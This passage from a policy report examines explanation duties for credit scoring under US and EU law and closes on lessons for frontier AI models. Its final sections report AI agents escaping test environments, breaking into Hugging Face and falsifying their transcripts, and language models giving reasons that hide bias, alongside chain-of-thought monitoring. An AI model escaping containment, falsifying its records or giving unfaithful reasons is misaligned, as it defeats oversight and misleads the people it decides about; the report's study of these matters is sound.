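| Total debt | 0.32 |
| Payments 30 days late | 0.30 |
| Payments 60 days late | 0.25 |
| Payments 90 days late | 0.25 |

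If the lender ranks the variables one by one, the letter gives the first four rows as its four reasons and leaves out late payments. If the lender groups the variables first, late payments add 0.80 and become the main reason. The problem is worse in larger models, because a model with hundreds of variables usually has many that measure nearly the same thing.

A lender that groups 1,500 variables under four broad phrases discards far more information than one that starts with 15, and it has more opportunity to hide something embarrassing. FinRegLab gives the example of lenders that use education to forecast income. Such a lender could write "educational attainment" or "insufficient income", but only the first would alert an applicant who thinks her degree should not affect her loan.

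### When the ranking omits the most useful reason

Even with a sensible reference and sensible groups, a lender still has to decide what makes one reason more important than another. Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an applicant who has four problems on her file. A short credit history and heavy card use add 4 to her risk score, but only because she has both. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is on the file. (The score is in log-odds, the same scale as z in Dana's regression.)

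| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

The Shapley method splits the joint 4 points equally between history and card use. A lender that gives two reasons would therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, she would have no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would lower her risk score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the factors in the letter.

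A letter giving the usual four reasons would include every factor in the table. But if two further problems added 2.3 and 2.1, they would take the last two places, and the letter would again leave out both card use and history.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. Suppose a model adds 4 points if an applicant has either of two problems, and no more if she has both. If she has both, fixing only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give each a value of zero, while the Shapley method would give each 2. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values needs to justify dividing joint effects this way, given that the letter is meant to help people find errors and improve.

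The two rankings always agree for a points-based scorecard, because each item has the same effect whatever else is on the file. This is an advantage of simple models that accuracy comparisons do not capture. A lender with a complex model could reduce the problem by running both rankings and examining any factor that ranks high on only one.

### Testing the explanation tools

Lenders with complex models also depend on software to find the reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools from several technology companies alongside free ones. It took 3,000 credit card applicants whom a boosted-tree model would have refused because it put their chance of default above 10%. Each tool had to name the four variables that counted most against each applicant. The study also ran the test on a logistic regression and on neural networks.

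Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decisions, so researchers tested indirectly whether the explanation tools gave faithful reasons. For each refused applicant, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four variables a tool had named. If those variables explained the refusal, the model should have refused the similar applicants too. The researchers also counted how many of the four variables each pair of tools shared.

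| | Regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes accepted, best group of SHAP tools | 9% | 4% |
| Look-alikes accepted, LIME tools | 18% | 28% |
| Look-alikes accepted, four variables chosen at random | 27% | 33% |
| Variables in common, best group of SHAP tools | 2.4 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 |
| Variables in common, LIME tools | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 |

LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single applicant, did little better on complex models than picking variables at random. The best SHAP tools did slightly better on complex models than on the regression, which is evidence that a lender can give faithful reasons without using a simple model.

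How a lender uses SHAP also matters. The best tools ranked variables by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Other tools ranked them by the size of their effect in either direction, and on complex models roughly one in five of their look-alikes was accepted. Ranking by size alone can place a variable high on the list even if it counted in the applicant's favour and so cannot be a reason for refusing her.

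Even two SHAP tools from the best group, applied to the same complex model and applicant, typically disagreed about more than half of the reasons. Sorting the variables into 14 categories, such as credit limits and severe delinquency, raised the overlap from 1.8 to about 2.3 reasons out of four. Blattner and colleagues say that much of the disagreement disappears once they allow for related variables, but on this measure the tools still differed on nearly two reasons in four. Part of the increase is also due to chance, because two tools are more likely to pick the same category out of 14 than the same variable out of several hundred.

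The tests covered identifying reasons but not wording the letter, partly because the companies could not tell what every variable meant. The models were also less refined than those lenders use.

### Correcting errors

Applicants can benefit from correcting their credit files only if the files contain errors. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, its researchers helped 1,001 people review their files at the three national credit bureaus. About 26% found a potentially important error, 21% had a file changed after they disputed it, and 13% saw a change in their score. For about 5%, the score rose enough to move them into a lower-risk category, which could mean cheaper credit.

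Those figures measure how common errors are, not how many get corrected because of notices. The participants had expert help, and the researchers did not select them for having been refused credit. Suppose 5% of 1,000 refused applicants had an error of this size. If one in five of those 50 people checked their file and won a dispute, the notices would have helped ten. The benefit therefore depends as much on the share who check as on the number of errors. Counting disputes does not reveal that share, because people also dispute entries they found without a notice.

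The law makes it fairly easy for an applicant to check her credit report. She has 60 days to get a free copy from the bureau named in the letter. Americans can now get free reports without being refused credit, so the letter is useful mainly because it prompts them to check at the right moment and identifies which bureau's report to check.

How well a notice helps someone find an error in her credit file depends on the error. FinRegLab gives the example of a student-loan default on the file of someone who never had a student loan. She would recognise that error as soon as she saw it. But Dana's letter would give only "proportion of card limits in use" as the reason. If the bureau had recorded her $10,000 limit as $1,000, she would have to get her credit report and check the figures to find the mistake.

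### Helping applicants qualify

The reasons for a refusal are different from advice on how to get approved. A bankruptcy may be the main reason for refusing someone, but it stays on a credit report for seven to ten years, so useful advice would focus on something the applicant can change sooner.

Blattner and colleagues measured the difference by asking companies to find changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year.

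| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants who would then pass |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% |

Nobody can act on a letter that lists 62 changes. For each of these models, at least a quarter of the proposed changes were also outside the range the researchers had seen in real records over a year. With boosted trees, the proposals typically included only one of the four variables the same company had named as principal reasons, and for 37% of applicants they included none.

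This is the clearest evidence that complex models make notices less useful, even when their reasons are faithful. It probably overstates the difficulty for people who narrowly missed approval, because the researchers drew refused applicants at random and many were far from the cutoff. They also treated variables as if each changed separately. But someone who pays off a card improves her balance, her share of limits in use and several averages at once, so this one action might account for many of the 62 changes.

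More detail can mislead people too. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments count much more heavily against a borrower when the mortgage is large. A borrower who learned this might rush to pay down her mortgage and fall behind on her other loans, which would make her a worse risk.

All of these results come from changing numbers in a file, so they do not show whether people who open the letter understand it or behave differently afterwards. Comparing recipients' scores before and after a refusal would not show the letter's effect, since people are often refused when their finances are at a low point, and many would recover without a letter. A lender could test the effect by randomly sending some refused applicants the standard notice and others a fuller one, then comparing their records a year later. At a CFPB event in 2021, some participants explored online notices that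 would let people try out different changes to their finances. FinRegLab thinks fewer people would use such a tool than read a letter, but those who used it might learn much more.

### Deterring discrimination

Lenders sometimes avoid data because they would have to disclose it. Some told FinRegLab that they had decided not to use browser cookies, or the channel through which an application arrived, even though their own analysis showed that the information helped predict default. They were concerned about the notice itself and about how customers and regulators would react.

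Defenders of the duty can say that it made lenders more cautious about using data their customers would find intrusive or unfair, while critics can say that it made predictions worse. The example doesn't show how much discrimination the duty prevented, because a lender may avoid cookies for reasons unrelated to race or sex.

Congress introduced the notices in the same 1976 amendments that extended ECOA's ban on discrimination beyond sex and marital status to race, religion, national origin and age. Any later fall in discrimination could therefore be due to the wider ban, the notices or both. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the notices work mainly against deliberate discrimination, where an honest letter would have to admit an unlawful reason. A lender whose neutral variables disadvantage a group can give accurate reasons without revealing that effect.

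Deterrence also depends on someone catching lenders that send inaccurate letters. An applicant can sue under ECOA, but punitive damages for an individual are capped at $10,000, and she will rarely know that she has a case. If Dana's bank left out its real main reason and named two plausible ones, she could not tell from the letter, though a bank examiner could find out by running her file through the model. A small number of lawsuits therefore would not prove that notices are accurate.

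### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB addressed black-box models in two circulars, which state how it interprets the law. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It also said that lenders must check the accuracy of any tool they use to explain a model, and warned that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not say which tools were acceptable or how accurate they had to be.

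In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that lenders could not simply pick the nearest phrase from the government's sample list if it failed to describe the real reason. The CFPB considered specific reasons especially important when a lender's algorithm used data from outside the application or credit file, since applicants might not know that the lender had that data. For example, a lender that used education or occupation to forecast income would probably not comply by writing "insufficient projected income".

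The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*, which lists the second under 2024, the year it appeared in the Federal Register). It withdrew 65 other guidance documents at the same time. According to NCLC (2025), the CFPB did not criticise the content of any of them. The bureau said it now preferred to issue guidance only where this would reduce the burden on companies, and that it might reissue some of the documents after a review.

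Withdrawing the circulars did not change what the law requires. ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretation all stayed in force, and the CFPB has to consult the public before it can drop the regulation or its interpretation, which it did not have to do for the circulars. The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B did not change the notice requirements. A lender that uses boosted trees must still give specific and accurate reasons, and may not leave out a principal one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still requires separate disclosures about credit reports and scores.

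In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its circulars on how these duties apply to explanation tools. The circulars never had the force of law, and NCLC argues that courts can still adopt their reasoning if they find it persuasive. But the CFPB also said that it was cutting back its own enforcement and leaving more of it to others. A lender that never tests its explanation tool is therefore as likely to break the law by sending inaccurate reasons as it was before the withdrawal, but the bureau is less likely to find out.

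## What the GDPR's rules on automated decisions have achieved

Europe's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), strengthened the duty to explain while the CFPB was retreating from its guidance on complex algorithms. In December 2023 the CJEU applied the GDPR's rules to credit-scoring companies, and in February 2025 it confirmed that people can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them. Both rulings arose from requests by applicants who had spent years trying to find out how a company had scored them.

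### Four articles and a missing word

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR share the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they apply at different times. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a credit bureau. Article 15 applies when the person asks. If someone applied for a loan from a German bank that decided by software alone, the bank would have to give them this information when they applied, and again if they requested it after being refused.

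Article 22 restricts automated decisions themselves. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition with exceptions, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

None of the four articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that lawmakers left it out of the articles deliberately, since they had considered a binding right and dropped it. They also pointed out that a notice under Article 13 comes before any decision, so it can describe only how the system works in general. They argued that Article 15, which uses the same words, requires no more.

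Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision under Article 22. The narrow reading would let the bank tell Dana only that it considers card use and length of credit history, while the broad reading would require it to tell her how those factors affected her application.

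### When a score counts as a decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the scoring company SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

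If the courts had accepted this, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU (2023) prevented this by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

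According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the CJEU relied on that finding to treat the score as a decision. Whether the ruling covers other scores and other lenders is therefore open to argument. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. An applicant can hardly dispute this, because she cannot see how a bank treats its other applicants.

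The ruling also meant that SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 that allow automated decisions. The German court thought that only a provision of German law could supply one, but doubted that this provision qualified, because it regulated how scores are used and not how they are calculated. The CJEU left that question to the German court. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA's scoring would be unlawful however clearly the company explained the results.

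### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her a bad risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

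An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had complied, even though the company had sent CK nothing more. She went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed: her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she also needed a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

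The CJEU instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

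The CJEU largely settled the 2017 dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. It held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it.

It is less clear how CK could tell whether an explanation was true. She may check that the company's data about her are correct, and the company must explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it sent her. But the company can object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must then give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. Countries cannot settle the outcome in advance by law, as Austria had done by generally denying access to trade secrets.

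Bauer and colleagues doubt that courts and regulators know enough about explanation methods to do this well. Procedures also differ between countries. Austrian authorities can examine the secret material without showing it to the applicant. German civil courts can order the parties to keep it confidential, but cannot withhold it from the applicant who is suing. (OQ took another route, by complaining to a regulator and then suing the regulator.)

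### What applicants have received in practice

According to Bauer and colleagues, SCHUFA gave consumers simplified explanations in an app and disclosed full details only to data protection authorities. They say it relied on logistic regression and boosted trees to avoid disclosing more sophisticated models in court. But boosted trees are black-box models, so this choice is weak evidence that the GDPR forced SCHUFA to use interpretable models.

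A better example came in March 2026, when SCHUFA introduced a score that consumers can recalculate themselves by adding up points for 12 published criteria. This went further than the CJEU required, and SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism, so the rulings may not have been the main cause. Comparing the accuracy of the new and older scores would directly test the critics' claim that explanation reduces accuracy.

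Courts have disagreed about how specific an explanation must be. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required explanations to include only how much each factor counts across all cases. The Amsterdam ruling, from April 2023, was one of several in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Courts elsewhere generally held that people are not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores.

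According to Bauer and colleagues, a regional court in Bayreuth went further in 2025 by telling a credit bureau to reveal how much each item of data had counted towards a person's score and what the score would have been without it. Dana, whom the two-split tree scored at 560, would receive the following under the different standards.

| Standard | What Dana would learn |
|---|---|
| US adverse-action notice | Card use and length of credit history counted against her |
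| General weights | Card use usually counts more than length of history |
| Effect of a change, as the CJEU suggested | Card use below 70% would give her 680, and an older account 620 |
| Score without each item, as in Bayreuth | 620 without her card use, and 590 without her length of history |

The last row shows the effects if the bank replaces the missing item with the average over four equally common kinds of borrower. The two items then lower her score by 60 and 30 points, or 90 in total, although her score is only 75 points below the average of 635. The sum is too large because a short history matters in this tree only when card use is heavy. A court that orders such disclosure therefore needs to say what should replace the missing item, and to warn the applicant that the effects may not add up to the difference between her score and the average.

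A model's general weights can mislead even when they are accurate. Górski gives the example of a model that usually puts half its weight on income but refuses a particular person because of credit history. Given only the general weights, that person might try to earn more when the problem was an old debt. The CJEU has ruled that an explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism, so courts will find it harder to accept general weights alone.

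People's requests for their data have revealed little about how credit scoring works. In OpenSCHUFA, a 2018 German campaign, volunteers requested their credit files and pooled them to reconstruct SCHUFA's scoring formula, but they did not recover it. OQ and CK, whose cases reached the EU's Court of Justice, each received a score without a usable account of how the company had calculated it. Their lawsuits can't show how often companies answer badly, because people who get a good explanation have no reason to sue.

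Regulators have fined some companies for inadequate explanations. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 after its software rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high income. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about scoring. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for inadequately explaining similar rejections. Fines of this size may not deter a large bank, although the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

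According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, the CJEU held in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request under the right of access if it is made solely to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. The ruling should not affect someone who wants to understand an automated refusal, but it may give companies another argument for delaying their response.

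### When a human signs the decision

Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, a company might try to escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The *SCHUFA* ruling makes this harder, because a score can count as an automated decision even if a bank employee formally makes the final one. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection authority noted that this could apply well beyond credit, because organisations often use AI systems, as they do credit scores, to prepare decisions that people then make.

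Another of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 rulings concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. A lower court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying with the ruling. The drivers had support that few loan applicants have, from a union and a group that specialises in workers' data.

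Neither court set a test that a company could apply in advance. How often reviewers disagree with the software is a poor measure of how carefully they review its decisions. If loan officers overturn 2% of refusals, they may be confirming the rest without reading them, or they may be reading carefully and finding few mistakes because the score is rarely wrong. A regulator could learn more by adding 100 test files that each contain a clear mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. Careful officers would catch most of these mistakes, so catching very few would suggest that the review is nominal.

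The rule also gives banks an incentive to let their officers overrule the score. A bank that gives them real power to do so may no longer owe applicants an explanation under Article 15, even though the score still influences every decision. Some applicants would then get a better review but lose the information they need to make use of it.

### Explanations that need other people's data

Explaining a complex model often requires past borrowers' records, which the GDPR allows a lender to reuse only if it can prove that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Bauer and colleagues note that European regulators generally treat training an AI model and using it as separate activities, each needing its own legal justification. A lender that trained a model on past borrowers' files may therefore break the law by using the same files to explain the model's decisions, a problem Bauer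 and colleagues call a "compliance trap".

The Bayreuth court ordered detailed calculations without discussing the problem, which suggests that it saw no conflict. Bauer and colleagues read the CJEU's ruling the same way. This gives lenders some reassurance but does not settle whether a conflict exists.

The CJEU's suggestion largely avoids the difficulty. The bank needs only Dana's file and the finished model to find out how her score would change if she used less of her card limits. It would also need other people's records to check whether the change was realistic or to compare her with a typical borrower.

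### Intermediaries or better reasons

The policy letter by Bauer and colleagues that warns of defensive simplification by lenders also proposes a remedy. An accredited intermediary would hold a lender's model, the necessary training data and the documentation in a secure system. It would give applicants who wanted an explanation a report listing the factors that counted most, some realistic changes that would have altered the result, and a warning about the method's limits. It would give supervisors a separate report on the whole model, including how it treated different groups. Neither report would reveal the model itself.

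This would stop a lender from choosing whichever explanation made it look best. The intermediary could not both advise a client on designing a model and certify that model's explanations, and supervisors would watch the intermediary closely if it depended on a few large clients for its fees. In their longer paper, Bauer and colleagues consider both a public agency, which would be more independent but perhaps slow, and a private business paid by lenders.

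Bauer and colleagues also identify a legal problem with the private version. The lender would still owe its own explanation under Article 15, and if that differed from the intermediary's report, an applicant could use the difference to claim damages. Two explanations given in good faith can easily differ, because the result depends on the method and the reference group. An intermediary could make explanations comparable by applying one standard to every lender, but that standard might not be the right one. Bauer and colleagues suggest pilot programmes but do not estimate what the system would cost.

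Górski thinks lenders are explaining the wrong thing. He distinguishes how someone arrives at a decision from how they justify it. A judge must give reasons based on the facts and the law, but she doesn't have to describe her brain activity or her mood. If she relies on an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert has decided. In his view, a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

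In a justification, the bank would state the relevant facts and rules, and why it considers them good grounds for refusing Dana. It might say that it must lend only to people who are likely to repay, that she uses 85% of her card limits, and that a certain share of similar borrowers had defaulted. She could then argue that the comparison was unfair or that her circumstances were different. In support, Górski cites earlier studies, including his own, in which lawyers struggled to make sense of the output of explanation tools.

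The weakness of this proposal is that a justification can be convincing without describing what the model did. A bank could refuse Dana because of her postcode but justify the refusal by her card use, which is the deception Babic and Cohen warn about. Górski would keep technical explanations alongside the legal reasons, and each could be checked against the other. For example, an examiner could check whether the factor in the justification had lowered the score. Górski is also working on systems in which language models would draft justifications. He acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact, and would add logical rules written by experts to limit the risk.

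### What newer EU laws add

Two later laws cover decisions in which a person takes part.

| Rule | Can human involvement take a decision outside the rule? | Who explains | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, if the human really decides | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some scoring companies | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No | The lender | The logic and risks of the automated processing, its effect on the decision, and a review |
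| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The organisation that uses the system | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, matters most to borrowers. It applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a nominal human reviewer. It also gives borrowers the right to state their views and ask for a review, which US credit law does not provide.

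Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk AI system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. But it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the directive already provides that right. Article 86 is therefore likely to be most useful elsewhere, for example when an employer looks at the test score of a job applicant like Kyle Behm before rejecting him.

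### Changes under way in the EU and the UK

The EU is revising both the AI Act and the GDPR through a package called the digital omnibus. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the AI Act changes in June 2026. One purpose of the original proposal was to delay the duties on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same definition of high risk, so a delay could also postpone its practical effect.

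In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that are not yet law. One would let companies rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. This would make automated lending easier to justify, but applicants would keep their right to human intervention. Another would let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

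The second proposal could affect people who use access requests in wider disputes, as Uber drivers did to defend their rights at work. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that a European Trade Union Institute study predicts the Commission's package will weaken employees' data rights. The proposal might also affect loan applicants seeking evidence of discrimination.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February. Negotiations between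 the Parliament and the member states can start only after that.

The Council's text might ease the compliance trap. The campaign group noyb, which opposes the change, says in its *AI* that companies using personal data "in the context of AI" could generally claim a legitimate interest in doing so. A lender might argue that this covers using past borrowers' files to explain its model, but the separate rule on reusing data for a new purpose would still apply.

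The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so companies cannot avoid these duties by adding a nominal reviewer. UK courts may consider the CJEU's two rulings but do not have to follow them, so a British applicant may not get as full an explanation as CK won.

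## What the credit experience implies for rules on frontier AI models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise two questions about explanation. The first is what explanation a bank or employer owes a person when it uses such a model to help make a decision about them. The second is whether the model's developer should have to explain to a regulator how the model works. Experience with credit scoring is a good guide to the first question but a weaker guide to the second.

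### When a language model helps decide about a person

The rules on adverse-action notices also cover language models, but few banks let them make lending decisions, so most of the recent research concerns hiring.

Human recruiters set a poor standard for fairness. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts a classic field experiment in which identical résumés received 50% more callbacks with white-sounding names than with African American ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran a similar test on 14 language models, with 24,024 paired applications for each, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names, and the only model that favoured white-sounding names also favoured men's. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume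 Matching* (2025) tested 12 models and found that recent ones showed less bias by race and gender, but that bias related to a candidate's education persisted.

An employer that audits one model and then upgrades to the next may therefore be relying on an audit that found the opposite of the new model's bias. As with Dana's letter, no applicant could discover this from an explanation of her own rejection.

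Unlike boosted trees, language models will give a reason for a decision when asked. But that reason is more text from the model, and it may not describe what produced the decision. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) tested this by changing one concept at a time in a question, such as a person's gender, and estimating how much each change affected the answer. Some of the models' explanations hid the influence of social bias.

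Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used a more direct test. Small open models chose between films or people in trivia questions, then named an option they had rejected and a fact they said was missing from its profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one set of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57), but in a second set of three it made no clear difference. The stated reasons seem to have affected the choice some of the time, though trivia answers from small models are weak evidence about a frontier model that screens job applicants.

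### True reasons that do not help

A language model can also write the letter explaining a decision it did not make. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, examined 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for refusals under fixed rules, including US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but the model mentioned only the assets. A family that followed this advice by reducing its assets and reapplying would be refused again.

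The condition for useful advice is simple. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of facts that each justify the refusal on their own, and C is the set of facts that the explanation names and the applicant can change, then changing C can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

The explanation must include at least one fact from every independent ground for refusal. In six of the seven rule systems, a single correct reason almost never met this condition when a refusal had two or more independent grounds.

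When a refusal had several grounds, true explanations were no more likely than false ones to show how it could be reversed, so checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the problem. The frontier models named enough facts to show this in 92% to 99% of these cases, but most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80% when there were four or more independent grounds. Asking the models for every rule that applied improved the results.

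Adverse-action notices can have the same problem. A bank that refuses Dana under five separate fixed policies could send her four accurate reasons, and she could fix all four and still be refused under the fifth policy.

Credit models rarely work through fixed rules alone, which makes their scores harder to explain. Some lenders and researchers propose using an attribution method such as SHAP, then having a language model turn the numbers into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models had to infer which variables mattered most without seeing attribution scores, their rankings generally agreed poorly with the reference rankings. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) adds that fluency makes false reasons more dangerous, because they can be more persuasive than the true one.

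### What the deployer can do

A bank that let a language model decide could test the reasons for a decision by changing one fact in Dana's file and running the model again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run of each version would not be enough. Suppose the model rejects her application 70% of the time, and 65% of the time if her card use is lower. The bank would need about 1,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could instead set the model to always choose its most likely words, which would make the result repeatable but would not make the reason for it clearer.

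The bank may not be able to inspect the model's reasoning either. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI vendors document, reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the original text, and that some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

The simplest solution is not to let the language model make the decision. It could read Dana's bank statements and extract her income and regular bills, which a scorecard would turn into a score. The bank would take its reasons from the scorecard, and Dana could check the extracted figures against her own records. Since simple models predict default nearly as well as complex ones, the bank would lose little accuracy. Hiring is harder, because nobody has an equally well-tested formula for judging a résumé. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act may at least entitle a rejected candidate to an explanation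 of the main elements of such a decision.

### What laws on frontier developers require

The new laws on developers mostly require testing, documentation and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company can meet these duties without being able to explain why its model produced any particular output.

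New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating their most capable models, reporting serious incidents and sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that this report covers monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for example whether it is about to cause harm. This commitment is closer to a duty to explain than anything in the two state laws, but a developer could meet it by reporting that its model's monitorability is poor.

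Congress has several proposals before it. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and require audits of the leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An auditor or a court could apply these rules by examining a model's behaviour and its developer's precautions, without an explanation of how the model works inside.

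### The case for requiring interpretability

The best-known argument for examining a model's internal workings is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Interpretability here means studying a neural network's internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. Amodei argued that developers grow these models through training more than they design them, so nobody can rule out that a model has learned to deceive. He wanted to have, by 2027, something like a brain scan for AI that could reliably find most problems.

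Amodei wrote that the duty to explain mortgage decisions legally blocks the use of opaque models. This overstates US law, which does not ban them.

A break-in in July 2026 made the need more concrete. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR, one of the investigating organisations, found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity.

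The incident also supports a cheaper remedy, which is to monitor the reasoning that models often write out before they answer or act, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, described this text as a promising but possibly fragile way to catch a model that intends to misbehave.

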